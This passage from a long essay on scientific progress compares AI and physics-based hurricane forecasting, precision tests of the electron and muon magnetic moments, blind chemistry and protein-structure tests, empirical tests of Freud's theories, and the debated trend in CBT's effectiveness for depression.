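Google DeepMind's model then improved on this. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain the company equates with about a decade of progress. The model has since done well in real time, which is a stronger test than forecasting past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season it slightly beat the Center's forecasters at 12 to 72 hours. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by early September 2026 its track forecasts were beating theirs by up to 30% at five days. It only matched them on storm strength, and its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell shifted more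 than theirs did, which matters to someone deciding whether to evacuate an island. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, also found that the best AI model gave better probabilities for storm location than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated.

AI forecasts of record-breaking weather are more contentious, because the models have no examples of it to learn from. *Beyond the record* (2026) discusses an assessment in which three AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much. It objects that the underestimate should grow with the size of the record whether or not a model can cope with new conditions. One problem is that testing only on days when records fell favours forecasters who predict records too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based forecasts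 usually do better on such tests, while AI forecasts generally do better when false alarms count for more than misses. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared the probabilities that each kind of model gave and found that AI did better even on record heat.

The AI models have improved prediction much more than explanation. Google DeepMind admits that nobody fully understands how its model predicts a storm's strength so well on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, which meteorologists had thought far too coarse. The models also depend on the older science. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the AI models were trained on a baseline from physics-based models.

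### The electron and the muon

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists can calculate its strength, called the *magnetic moment*, more precisely than almost anything else. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation gives a value of exactly 1 in natural units. According to quantum electrodynamics (QED), the later theory of light and charged particles, an electron continually emits and reabsorbs photons, which makes the magnet slightly stronger. Julian Schwinger calculated the largest correction in 1948. It is α/2π, where α is the *fine-structure constant*, a measure of the strength of the electric force equal to about 1/137.

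Further corrections involve higher powers of α, so they shrink quickly, but the number of processes that theorists must add up, each drawn as a diagram, grows roughly tenfold at each step. With the value of α measured on rubidium atoms, the sum runs as follows:

| Corrections included | New diagrams | Predicted moment |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dirac) | – | 1 |
| First (Schwinger) | 1 | 1.001 161 410 |
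| Second | 7 | 1.001 159 637 |
| Third | 72 | 1.001 159 652 231 |
| Fourth | 891 | 1.001 159 652 175 |
| Fifth, plus small effects of other particles and forces | 12,672 | 1.001 159 652 180 25 |
| *Measured value* | | *1.001 159 652 180 59* |

The next step would take about 120,000 diagrams, according to *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (2025).

Experimenters have kept pace. In the late 1940s they knew the electron's magnetic moment to about five parts in 100,000. *New Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment and the Fine Structure Constant* (2008) reported a measurement on a single trapped electron, with an uncertainty 15 times smaller than that of the best 1987 measurement. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reduced the uncertainty by a further factor of 2.2, to 0.13 parts per trillion. The 2022 team did not compare its result with earlier measurements or with theory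 until it had finished.

The agreement is not quite as good as the table suggests, because the prediction requires a value for α, and the two best measurements disagree. *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025) reports that with the rubidium value, the measured moment exceeds the prediction by 0.34 parts per trillion, about twice the uncertainty. With the value from caesium atoms, it falls short by 1.02 parts per trillion, nearly four times the uncertainty, which would normally count as serious trouble for the theory. Until someone finds out which experiment went wrong, *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) reports agreement only to about 0.7 parts per trillion, which is still like knowing the distance from London to New York to within the width of a red blood cell.

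The muon, a particle like the electron but about 207 times heavier, is a harder test. Its extra mass makes it far more sensitive to undiscovered heavy particles and to the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together and whose effects are much harder to calculate. For the muon, physicists quote only the excess over 1, in units of one part in 100 billion. In 2020 a large group of theorists agreed on a prediction of 116,591,810, give or take 43. By 2023 experiments at the American laboratories Brookhaven and Fermilab gave an average of 116,592,059, give or take 22. The gap was about five times the combined uncertainty, and many physicists hoped it pointed to new particles.

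The gap closed in 2025, mostly because the prediction changed. Fermilab's final result moved the experimental average only slightly, to 116,592,071.5, with an uncertainty of 14.5. But the theorists' update, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), raised the prediction to 116,592,033, with an uncertainty of 62. The difficulty was in calculating the strong force's contribution, since the QED part has an uncertainty of only 0.2, according to *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments*. In 2020 the theorists had inferred the strong force's contribution from collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. In 2025 they took it from supercomputer simulations, after a new collision experiment in Novosibirsk had contradicted the older ones.

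The conflict went away when theorists changed their method, but calling this patching would be too harsh. One group had published a simulation pointing this way before Fermilab announced any results, although its members knew the earlier Brookhaven result, and other groups later confirmed key parts of the calculation independently. But the new prediction is less precise than the old one, which makes it easier to agree with, and nobody has yet explained why the collision experiments disagree.

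### Chemical accuracy and blind tests

Chemists conventionally aim to get energies right to about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a target called *chemical accuracy*. A mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules, and breaking one of methane's carbon–hydrogen bonds takes about 105 kilocalories per mole. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

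Chemists can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for only the smallest molecules. For the rest, most use *density functional theory*, which works from the electron density, or how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines a molecule's lowest energy through a universal rule, the exact functional. Nobody knows the rule in a usable form, so chemists have invented hundreds of approximations to it.

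The approximations improved a great deal. In 1997 Larry Curtiss and colleagues compared several on 148 molecules. The average error in the energy of forming a molecule was about 91 kilocalories per mole for a simple functional from 1980, about 7 for one from 1988, and about 3 for the popular B3LYP, from the early 1990s. (B3LYP had a slight advantage, since its three adjustable numbers were fitted to some of the same molecules.) In 2025 researchers at Microsoft trained a neural network, Skala, that reduced the error for small molecules to about 1.

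In 2017, though, Michael Medvedev and colleagues argued in *Science* that density functional theory was "straying from the path" to the exact functional. They checked the electron densities that 128 functionals predicted for 14 atoms and ions. The densities became more accurate until the early 2000s, then on average got worse, even as the energies kept improving. They blamed functionals with dozens of adjustable numbers fitted to known energies. DSGE models with too many adjustable parts raise the same worry.

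Kasper Kepp replied that tiny, highly charged ions are a poor guide to the molecules chemists care about. Kurt Brorsen, Sharon Hammes-Schiffer and colleagues then tested 90 functionals on two-atom molecules, and found that accurate energies no longer went with accurate densities in one of the three main families of functional, but still did in the other two. In 2018 Diptarka Hait and Martin Head-Gordon compared 88 functionals on 200 dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule. The best, of a type that came into use around 2006, had errors of about 4%, as good as a method that needs much more computation. So Medvedev was probably right about some heavily fitted functionals and wrong if he meant the whole field. The argument quickly led to tests that both sides could accept, which Kuhn would have recognised as puzzle-solving.

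Predicting known energies is still a fairly forgiving test, because chemists can look up the answers. Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run a stricter one. It gives research groups the diagram of a molecule and asks them to predict how the molecules will pack into a crystal, while a referee holds back the unpublished structure. Crystal packing matters to drug companies. In 1998 Abbott had to withdraw capsules of the HIV drug ritonavir because the drug had started to crystallise in a new, much less soluble form. Predicting the packing is very hard because rival packings often differ in energy by less than half a kilocalorie per mole.

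In the third test, in 2004, 18 groups had three guesses at each molecule's crystal structure, and only one guess was right. In 2007, 14 groups made 13 correct predictions, and one group ranked the right structure first for all four targets, using density functional theory with a correction for the weak attraction between molecules. In 2010 fewer groups succeeded with the small molecules, but two correctly predicted the structure of a large, flexible one. In 2016 every target was predicted by at least one group, except one crystal form of a former drug candidate. The seventh test, published in 2024, included a copper compound and a very flexible drug candidate, and few groups correctly predicted the hardest targets. Since the organisers keep choosing harder molecules, the success rate understates the progress.

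Biochemists have run similar blind tests of protein structure every two years since 1994. Thompson and colleagues describe the scoring scale, on which 100 is a perfect match with the structure found in the laboratory. On the hardest targets, the best groups scored around 40 for about a decade. Then in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87. The field's recent record would have made it look stagnant in 2016, so critics of other fields should be a little careful about judging them the same way.

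### Where prediction fails

Seismologists still cannot predict when a large earthquake will strike. Their best-known attempt was at Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had come roughly every 22 years since 1857. In 1985 the US Geological Survey endorsed a forecast, made with 95% confidence, that the next would come by 1993, and scientists covered the area with instruments. It came in 2004, with no clear warning signs. The forecast was based on six earthquakes, about half the number of American recessions that economists can study. Seismologists are better at estimating probabilities, such as the chance of a large earthquake in a region over thirty years, and at predicting how aftershocks die away.

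Physicists have had the equations for turbulence since the first half of the nineteenth century but still cannot follow every eddy in a large flow. Engineers use approximations with constants fitted to experiments, and Bauer and colleagues explain that weather models must also approximate whatever is too small for their grid. Osborne Reynolds showed in 1883 that smooth flow through a pipe turns turbulent as it speeds up, but it took physicists until 2011 to settle the speed at which the turbulence sustains itself.

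Progress can be uneven even within a single subject, such as superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. A 1957 theory explained the ordinary kind, and physicists now use it to predict new ones. In 2017 theorists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct under enormous pressure at around 280 kelvin, and within two years experimenters found that it did so at about 250. But Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a different kind experimentally in 1986, in copper compounds, and theorists still have no agreed explanation for it.

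Fundamental physics may weaken the critics' comparison more than any other field. Physicists had assembled the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and forces, by the mid-1970s. It predicted particles that experimenters found in 1983, 1995 and 2012, but attempts to go beyond it have a poor record. A theory proposed in 1974 implied that protons decay. Experimenters looked for the decays and found none, which ruled out the theory's simplest version. This is how Popper thought science should work. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, has fared worse. When the Large Hadron Collider failed to find the partners where many theorists expected them, some theorists revised their predictions to higher masses, beyond the collider's reach. Lakatos would have called this degenerating. The surprising discoveries of 1998, that neutrinos have mass and that the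 expansion of the universe is speeding up, came from observation.

### A benchmark for the other fields

Physics and chemistry have become better at predicting most of what their practitioners regularly measure, but the rate of improvement varies enormously. Uncertainty in the electron's magnetic moment has shrunk about thirtyfold since 1987. Errors in hurricane track forecasts have fallen by around 7% a year for two decades. Errors in ordinary temperature forecasts have fallen by about 1% a year, and the date of the next large earthquake is about as uncertain as it ever was.

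Weather forecasting is a much better comparison than the electron for economists forecasting growth or psychologists forecasting behaviour. Reducing forecast error by 1% a year is a modest target, since at that rate the error takes about seventy years to halve. Meteorologists can detect such gradual improvement because they score forecasts every day, all over the world. Economists have only a dozen recessions to go on, so they could be improving just as fast without being able to show it.

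## Whether Freudian theory can be tested, and what the tests found

Freud left no dated forecasts to score, so testing his theory means looking for something that should not happen if he was right, and Popper thought the theory ruled nothing out.

### Popper's two men

Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can say the first man suffered from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and the second had achieved *sublimation*, which means turning a forbidden wish towards a higher aim. A follower of Adler can say both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue.

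In 1919 Popper described a case to Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted this case as part of that experience too.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics who took up psychoanalysis in the 1970s, thought the drowning example was a poor argument. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out his objections. Some people do drown children and others rescue them, so a good theory of behaviour ought to explain both, just as Newton's laws help explain both why stones fall and why balloons rise. Popper also invented the example rather than taking one from Freud. Finally, a Freudian can explain both men only by making convenient assumptions about their childhoods, and a physicist with the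 same freedom could explain any orbit.

The question is therefore whether Freudians assume such things more freely than physicists do. The philosopher Frank Cioffi was sure that Freud did. He argued that Freud stated his claims narrowly until contrary evidence turned up, then restated them broadly. He also said that Freud welcomed evidence from outside the consulting room, such as observations of children, until it went against him, and then insisted that only trained analysts could judge. Grünbaum went back to the passages Cioffi had used and concluded that Cioffi had misread them.

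### A claim that could fail

Grünbaum's favourite example of a testable claim is about paranoia. Freud held that a man develops delusions of persecution because he is repressing homosexual desire. He can't bear the thought "I love him", so he turns it into "I hate him". He then projects the hatred onto the other man and believes "he hates me". If the delusion requires repressed desire, a paranoid person's first persecutor should be of the same sex, and people who openly act on homosexual desire should not become paranoid.

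Freud recognized that a case of paranoia could contradict his theory, and in 1915 he published one whose title described it as running counter to the psychoanalytic theory of the disease. A young woman believed that her male lover had arranged for someone to photograph them together in secret. At a second interview she mentioned an older woman, her superior at work, whom she suspected of discussing the affair with him. Freud decided that this woman, who resembled the patient's mother, was the original persecutor, and that the case therefore didn't contradict the theory. The theory could have failed here, since the patient might not have mentioned any woman. But the test wasn't very severe if Freud was free to keep looking until he found one.

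In a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum pointed to two groups of people who exist but should not if Freud was right: paranoid people who are openly and actively homosexual, and paranoid people whose persecutors have always been of the opposite sex. He had also proposed a test on whole populations. If people repress homosexual desire because of the taboo against it, paranoia should become rarer as the taboo weakens. Acceptance of homosexuality has since risen steeply in many Western countries, but delusions of persecution are still among the most common symptoms of psychosis there, though changes in diagnosis make this a crude comparison.

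The philosopher Thomas Nagel, on the other side of the exchange, called the claim about paranoia implausible on its face. He thought Freud's achievement was to extend everyday explanations of behaviour to motives people do not know they have. His example was an elderly man who reportedly fell asleep whenever the radio broadcast stock market reports. More than fifty years earlier, the man's father had told him to listen to them. Nagel saw no credible explanation other than an unconscious conflict with the father, while Grünbaum suggested that the man was bored.

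Sass (1998) replies to Grünbaum that the paranoia claim may be refutable but many of Freud's other claims are not. That seems right, so Popper was partly right too. But Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that Popper misidentified the theory's weakness. In Grünbaum's view, Freud's main claims can be tested, but the evidence for them is bad.

### The argument from cures

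Most of Freud's evidence came from what patients told him, and critics objected from the beginning that patients might be telling him what he wanted to hear. Freud took this seriously. "What is advantageous to our therapy is damaging to our researches", he admitted in 1917. His answer was that an analyst could talk a patient into a false belief but could not cure the patient with it, because the conflict would yield only to ideas that "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum calls this the *tally argument*, and it can be laid out as follows:

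1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses.
2. Nobody recovers lastingly from a neurosis without that insight.
3. This patient has recovered lastingly after analysis.
4. So the analyst's account of the causes was correct.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on whether its premises are true. Some people recover from neuroses without treatment, as Freud conceded. In 1952 Hans Eysenck estimated that about two-thirds do. Later reviewers thought that much too high, but even a few lasting recoveries without insight are enough to refute the claim that lasting recovery always requires it.

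Patients also recover with therapists who never discuss childhood. Freudians replied that such treatments remove the symptom but leave the conflict, so a new symptom should replace the old one. In 1975 Bruce Sloane and colleagues published a trial in which they assigned 94 patients to analytically oriented therapy, behaviour therapy or a waiting list. They found no sign of replacement symptoms in the patients whose main problems had improved.

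The claim that only psychoanalysis gives correct insight is harder to test, because testing it requires another way to tell which insights are correct. But analysts disagree about what causes patients' problems. Freud blamed forbidden wishes, while Heinz Kohut, who founded a school called self psychology, blamed early damage to the sense of self and credited recovery to the analyst's empathy. If Kohut's patients and Freud's both got better, at least one group did so without correct insight into the causes.

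The psychiatrist Judd Marmor noticed in 1962 that the patients of each school seemed to produce just the material that fit the school's theory. Suggestion can also create memories. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of real childhood events, supplied by relatives, and an invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the invented event, at least in part. Freud once conceded that suggestion might have produced most of the dreams analysts find useful, but he said this did not make his results less reliable, which surprised Popper.

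Freud's earliest evidence may have been his best. He and Breuer reported that each hysterical symptom went away when the patient recalled the event that had set it off. They argued that if the patients' faith in the treatment had cured them, all the symptoms would have gone at once. The argument is good but not decisive, because a patient who sees the doctor looking for a memory behind each symptom may come to expect the symptom to go when the memory is found. Freud weakened the argument more seriously when he later found that even brilliant results could vanish if his relationship with the patient went wrong.

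Grünbaum argues in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that even if every patient's report were reliable, the reports could not show what causes neurosis. Finding a repressed wish in a hundred neurotic patients proves little without knowing how common such wishes are in healthy people. The objection applies equally to Freud's successors if they rely on the same kind of evidence.

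In *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, Greenwood reads Freud more charitably, as making a claim about why analysis works, not how well it works, but grants that Freud never tested that claim either.

### Repression

Freud called repression the cornerstone of psychoanalysis. His theory requires that people tend to forget things because they are painful, and he said this tendency seemed to him quite universal. But he also admitted that distressing memories are often impossible to get rid of. Grünbaum (2012) points out in *A century of psychoanalysis* that something other than painfulness must then determine which memories people forget, and that Freud never properly worked out what it was.

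The American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig tried to produce repression in the laboratory in the 1930s. In the best-known version, he gave people a set of jigsaw puzzles and let them finish only half of the puzzles. People who thought they were helping to test the puzzles tended to remember the unfinished ones, while those who thought the puzzles measured their intelligence tended to remember the ones they had finished, as if they had pushed the failures out of mind. When Rosenzweig sent Freud some early results, Freud replied that he could not put much value on them, because his clinical observations were so reliable that they needed no experimental support.

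In 1969 David Holmes and a colleague found that distraction, rather than repression, could explain results like these. They gave one group of students a threatening personality test and distracted another group with film clips. Both groups then remembered fewer words than a control group, and both caught up after the experimenters explained the study. Worry had apparently distracted the first group much as the films had distracted the second. In 1990 Holmes reviewed sixty years of laboratory work and found no controlled evidence of repression.

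Michael Anderson and Collin Green revived the subject in 2001. They taught people pairs of words, then showed them one word of a pair and told them not to think of the other. After sixteen attempts, people remembered the unwanted word somewhat less often than words they had neither practised nor avoided. Later experiments have found this effect on average, though it is small and some attempts to repeat it have failed. The participants were deliberately avoiding harmless words, whereas Freud's patients supposedly hid terrible wishes from themselves without knowing it.

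Studies of real trauma test repression more directly. In the early 1990s, Linda Meyer Williams interviewed 129 women whose childhood sexual abuse had been documented in hospital records about 17 years earlier, and 38% did not report it. But some had been very young when they were abused, and others may have preferred not to tell a stranger. In a similar study in 2003, Gail Goodman and colleagues found that more than 80% of participants reported the documented abuse. Ordinary forgetting and reticence could explain most of the cases in which participants did not.

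### Dreams

Freud claimed that a repressed childhood wish causes every dream, and that the dream shows the wish coming true, usually in disguise. Most people have had dreams in which something they dread happens, and Freud had to explain these as disguised wishes. Grünbaum objects that Freud's method makes finding a wish nearly inevitable, because the analyst searches the patient's associations for one and stops when one turns up. In 1920 Freud admitted an exception, the nightmares in which soldiers relived their terrors.

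Freud thought the dreams of small children were the simplest evidence that dreams fulfil wishes, because children that young had not yet learned to disguise what they wanted. After a day without food, his daughter Anna, aged 19 months, called out the names of strawberries and other foods in her sleep. David Foulkes tested this idea in the 1970s by bringing children into a sleep laboratory over several years and waking them during the phase when adults dream most. The youngest, aged three to five, usually reported no dream at all. The dreams they did report were typically still, bland scenes, such as an animal standing somewhere, and seldom showed a wish coming true.

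In 2004 Daniel Wegner and colleagues published an experiment whose result looks more Freudian. They asked students to think of someone they knew, and then to avoid thinking about that person for five minutes before going to sleep. These students dreamed about the person more than students who had deliberately thought about the person. So suppressing a thought can bring it back in a dream. But whether the student was attracted to the person made no difference, and it should have if dreams fulfil wishes.

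### The Oedipus complex and the anal character

In the 1970s, the psychologists Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg reviewed the existing studies of Freud's theories. Their later book, *Freud Scientifically Reappraised*, covered newer work on Oedipal conflicts, personality types, dreams and disorders. In the first review, they concluded that Freud was right about a respectable number of things and wrong about some important ones. They found no support for the idea that a remembered dream is just camouflage for a hidden wish. They thought boys did show something like the rivalry and anxiety Freud described, but that a boy comes to take after his father because the father is warm, whereas Freud attributed this to fear.

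Eysenck thought such scores were too generous, because a result can agree with Freud and still have a more ordinary explanation. In 1963 Calvin Hall found that strangers in dreams are more often male than female, especially in men's dreams, and that dreamers have more hostile encounters with the male strangers. Hall took these men to stand for the father. But men may dream of hostile men because they meet hostile men in waking life.

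Lloyd Silverman's 1978 dart-throwing experiment was a bolder test. Male students threw darts after seeing a sentence flashed too briefly to read. They scored better after "Beating Dad is OK" than after "Beating Dad is wrong" or a neutral sentence. Hardly anyone would have expected this without Freud's theory, so it is the kind of prediction Lakatos wanted. Alfred Heilbrun soon tried and failed to replicate the finding, and other attempts had mixed results.

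Freud also argued that societies forbid incest because people want it. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found a way to check this in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Custom here demanded the match, so nobody had to repress anything, yet these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. Wolf concluded that growing up together dulls attraction, as the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck had proposed in 1891. (The couples were like siblings, so the finding bears only indirectly on a child's feelings for a parent.)

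Some evidence supports Freud over Westermarck. In 2010 Chris Fraley and Michael Marks found that people rated strangers as more attractive after a subliminal glimpse of a photograph of their opposite-sex parent. Defenders of Westermarck replied that people tend to like anything familiar, and that rating a stranger's face in a laboratory is very different from desiring a relative.

Freud seems to have noticed a real personality type but got its cause wrong. In 1908 he claimed that orderliness, stinginess and obstinacy go together, and that this "anal" character comes from early pleasure in the bowels, which later analysts tied to toilet training. Researchers have mostly found that the traits do go together to some extent. But when Halla Beloff studied students and their mothers in 1957, the students' scores were unrelated to when they had been toilet-trained. The scores were related to how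 "anal" their mothers were, which heredity or example could explain.

### Westen's defence

Frederick Crews, a literary critic and former Freudian, thought there was "literally nothing to be said" for any part of Freud's system, scientifically or therapeutically. In *The Verdict on Freud*, Crews (1996) welcomed a growing body of work that no longer shared any of Freud's premises. The best-known reply is *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud*, in which Westen (1998), a psychologist at Harvard, complains that critics attack Freud's theory as it stood in the 1920s, which Freud has been unable to revise since his death in 1939.

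Westen argues that five of Freud's ideas have held up:

- Much of mental life, including feelings and motives, is unconscious.
- Mental processes run in parallel, so people can have conflicting feelings about the same person.
- Personality starts to form in childhood, and early experience shapes later relationships.
- People's mental pictures of themselves and others guide how they behave.
- Growing up means learning to manage sexual and aggressive feelings, and moving from dependence to mature interdependence.

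To check that therapists believed these five statements, Westen sent them to 150 psychodynamic clinicians along with five older ones about subjects such as the Oedipus complex and Freud's theory of instincts. The 86 who replied agreed more strongly with his five than with any of the older ones.

The evidence is best for the first idea. In 1985 Marcia Johnson and colleagues showed photographs of two men to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that prevents people from forming new memories, and told them that one man was good and the other bad. Weeks later the patients still mostly preferred the man described as good, though they remembered almost none of what they had been told. Westen points out that for most of the twentieth century psychoanalysts were nearly alone in insisting that unconscious processes mattered, while academic psychologists denied it.

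Grünbaum objects that this is a different kind of unconscious from Freud's. Memory, perception and judgement involve a lot of processing that people cannot observe in themselves, but this processing is mostly sensible, and nobody had to repress it. Freud's unconscious is full of repressed wishes and works illogically, so evidence for the first kind does not support it.

The psychoanalyst Howard Shevrin and his colleagues interviewed patients with phobias, picked out words that seemed to express the unconscious conflict behind each phobia, and flashed them while recording the patients' brain activity. Shevrin reported in The New York Review of Books that the patients' brain responses to these words grouped together when they saw the words subliminally but not when they saw them consciously, as though a defence had blocked the grouping. The design is ingenious, but the samples were small, and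 the grouping shows at most that the words were related for the patient, not that the conflict caused the phobia.

Freud's list of defences has held up better in experiments than his account of what they defend against. In 1998 Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer looked for signs of seven of the defences in social psychology experiments. They found good evidence for denial, for *isolation* (keeping an unwelcome thought apart from others) and for *reaction formation*, in which someone who fears having a shameful trait displays the opposite one. They found little support for displacement and none for sublimation, which is supposed to explain Popper's rescuer. But the people in these experiments were mostly protecting their self-esteem rather than hiding sexual or aggressive impulses.

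Westen's other ideas are harder to prove wrong. Few people ever doubted that someone could both love and resent a parent. The claim that early experience shapes personality is more definite, and twin studies count somewhat against it, because growing up in the same home adds surprisingly little to siblings' similarity after accounting for shared genes. Westen has mostly kept the parts of Freud's theory that rule out the fewest observations, as Popper would have expected of a theory that survived this way.

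### Neuropsychoanalysis

Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist who trained as an analyst, thinks brain research can support a much more specific claim of Freud's, that dreams begin with wanting. In the 1990s he asked more than 300 neurological patients about their dreams. The leading theory at the time, proposed by Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley, was that the brainstem sends more or less random signals upwards during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and the rest of the brain makes a story from them as best it can. Solms found that damage to certain fibres deep in the frontal lobes could stop patients dreaming even when the brainstem regions that produce REM sleep were intact. These fibres carry dopamine and belong to a system that drives animals to seek food, sex and other rewards, which is why Solms took the finding as support for Freud.

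Hobson answered that wanting something is very different from disguising a childhood wish, and the lesions provide no evidence about disguise, though they do count against the idea that dreams are just noise from the brainstem. That is a real contribution, but a neuroscientist who had never read Freud could accept it without changing any other belief.

Solms's later work departs further from Freud. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms argues that feelings arise in the upper brainstem and are conscious by nature. The *id*, Freud's name for the seat of instinct, would therefore be conscious, though Freud considered it the most deeply unconscious part of the mind. Solms also recasts repression as habit. A child who cannot solve an emotional problem settles on a poor solution, practises it until it becomes automatic, and still uses it as an adult without knowing why. This is plausible, but it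 is close to what cognitive therapists say about automatic thoughts and what neuroscientists say about habits generally.

Some analysts object to neuropsychoanalysis altogether. Rachel Blass and Zvi Carmeli argued in 2007 that psychoanalysis is about what experiences mean to people, and that brain scans cannot determine what those experiences mean. The French cognitive scientist Franck Ramus worried instead, in 2013, that neuropsychoanalysts were putting Freudian names on things other researchers had found independently.

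Answering Ramus requires a prediction that other neuroscientists would not make, and there are a few candidates. Freud called dreams the guardians of sleep because he thought they satisfy wishes that might otherwise wake the sleeper. If so, people who lose the ability to dream should sleep badly. Solms found some support for this in patients' own reports, but brain damage disturbs sleep for many other reasons. In 2004 Matthias Bischof and Claudio Bassetti described a woman who had stopped dreaming after a stroke, and recordings showed that her sleep was essentially normal. One patient cannot settle the question, but the result counts against his theory.

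Other possible evidence comes from patients with false beliefs. Some people with brain damage invent memories to fill gaps, and Aikaterini Fotopoulou, Solms and colleagues found that these inventions tend to be more pleasant than the truth. A simple malfunction of memory would not obviously explain this. But healthy people also misremember things in their own favour, and psychologists explain that without appealing to infantile wishes. In the 1990s V. S. Ramachandran put cold water in the ear of a stroke patient who insisted that her paralysed arm was fine. For a while she admitted that it had been paralysed for days, and later she denied it again. This reminded Ramachandran of repression, since the knowledge had evidently been there all along. But cold water in the ear also shifts attention towards the neglected side of the body, and that alone may explain her temporary admission.

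### What psychologists dropped and what they kept

Lakatos judged a change to a theory by whether it led to a surprising prediction that came true. Most of Freud's own changes did not. When soldiers' nightmares contradicted his theory that dreams fulfill wishes, he added a compulsion to repeat painful experiences and then a death instinct, but neither gave researchers a new prediction to test.

The clearest success came from John Bowlby, an analyst who gave up a large part of the core of Freud's theory. Freud thought babies become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Bowlby argued in 1958 that babies have an inborn need to stay close to someone who protects them, whoever feeds them. In the same year Harry Harlow published experiments in which infant monkeys had two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging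 to the cloth one, even when all their milk came from the wire one. Analysts were hostile to Bowlby at first, but his attachment theory became one of the most productive in developmental psychology.

Psychologists adopted several of Freud's other ideas, removed the sexual content, and tested what was left. One was *transference*, the tendency of patients to treat the analyst like someone from their past. In the 1990s Susan Andersen and colleagues described strangers to students, who weren't told that the descriptions had been written to resemble someone important in their own lives. The students liked or disliked the stranger depending on how they felt about that person, and wrongly remembered the stranger as having traits that only that person had. These results don't depend on a buried childhood wish. Freud's most distinctive claims have fared worst: that the Oedipus complex is at the centre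 of every neurosis, that all dreams disguise wishes, that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia, and that only insight cures.

Giving up a false theory is progress for Popper, who thought science advances by finding errors, and probably for Bird, since knowing that a claim is false is knowledge. Lakatos also required a better theory to take its place. Horgan, in Scientific American, compares Freud's theory with phlogiston. Chemists replaced phlogiston with Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, which explained why metals get heavier when they burn, a puzzle under the phlogiston theory. Nobody has replaced Freud's theory with another of the same scope. Psychologists instead have separate theories of attachment, memory, emotion and self-deception, each of which covers much less and is much easier to refute.

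It also matters why people gave the theory up. Beck did so because a test went against him, but many others seem just to have lost interest. Paul Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in much of psychology usually end this way, neither confirmed nor refuted. Meehl, himself a practising analyst, later warned that unless analysts could answer Grünbaum, people would go on accepting or rejecting psychoanalysis mostly as a matter of taste, and would slowly abandon it. TAP Magazine's *Revisiting Freud's "Discrediting"* argues that the evidence for psychoanalysis is much better than its reputation, but acknowledges that many established analysts do not know what that evidence is.

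## Whether CBT has become more effective or better understood

Beck left psychoanalysis for a treatment that other people could test, and since the late 1970s they have tested it more than any other talking therapy. That is long enough to check whether the treatment has become more effective over time, as weather forecasts have become more accurate.

### A disputed decline

The best-known search for a trend in CBT's effectiveness found a decline. Johnsen and Friborg (2015), in *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy as an anti-depressive treatment is falling*, collected 70 studies of CBT for depression published between 1977 and 2014. On average, patients' scores improved by 1.58 standard deviations on Beck's depression questionnaire and by 1.69 on a scale that clinicians fill in. Both improvements shrank steadily with the year of publication, as did the share of patients who recovered.

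These figures are very large because they mostly compare patients with themselves before treatment. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) found that people on waiting lists improve by 0.37 standard deviations, and those who get only their doctors' usual care by 0.64. The Incidental Economist's *Is CBT losing its effectiveness?* notes that only 17 of the 70 studies were randomised trials.

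In 2017, Brjánn Ljótsson and colleagues reanalysed the data, allowing the slope of the trend to change over time, and found that the fall had stopped in 1995. *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy are not systematically falling* (Cristea, Stefan and colleagues, 2017) kept only randomised trials and added 30 that the first analysis had missed. It found no decline when comparing treated patients with controls. Comparisons of patients before and after treatment showed a decline in some analyses but not others, and in some of those the decline appeared only in American studies.

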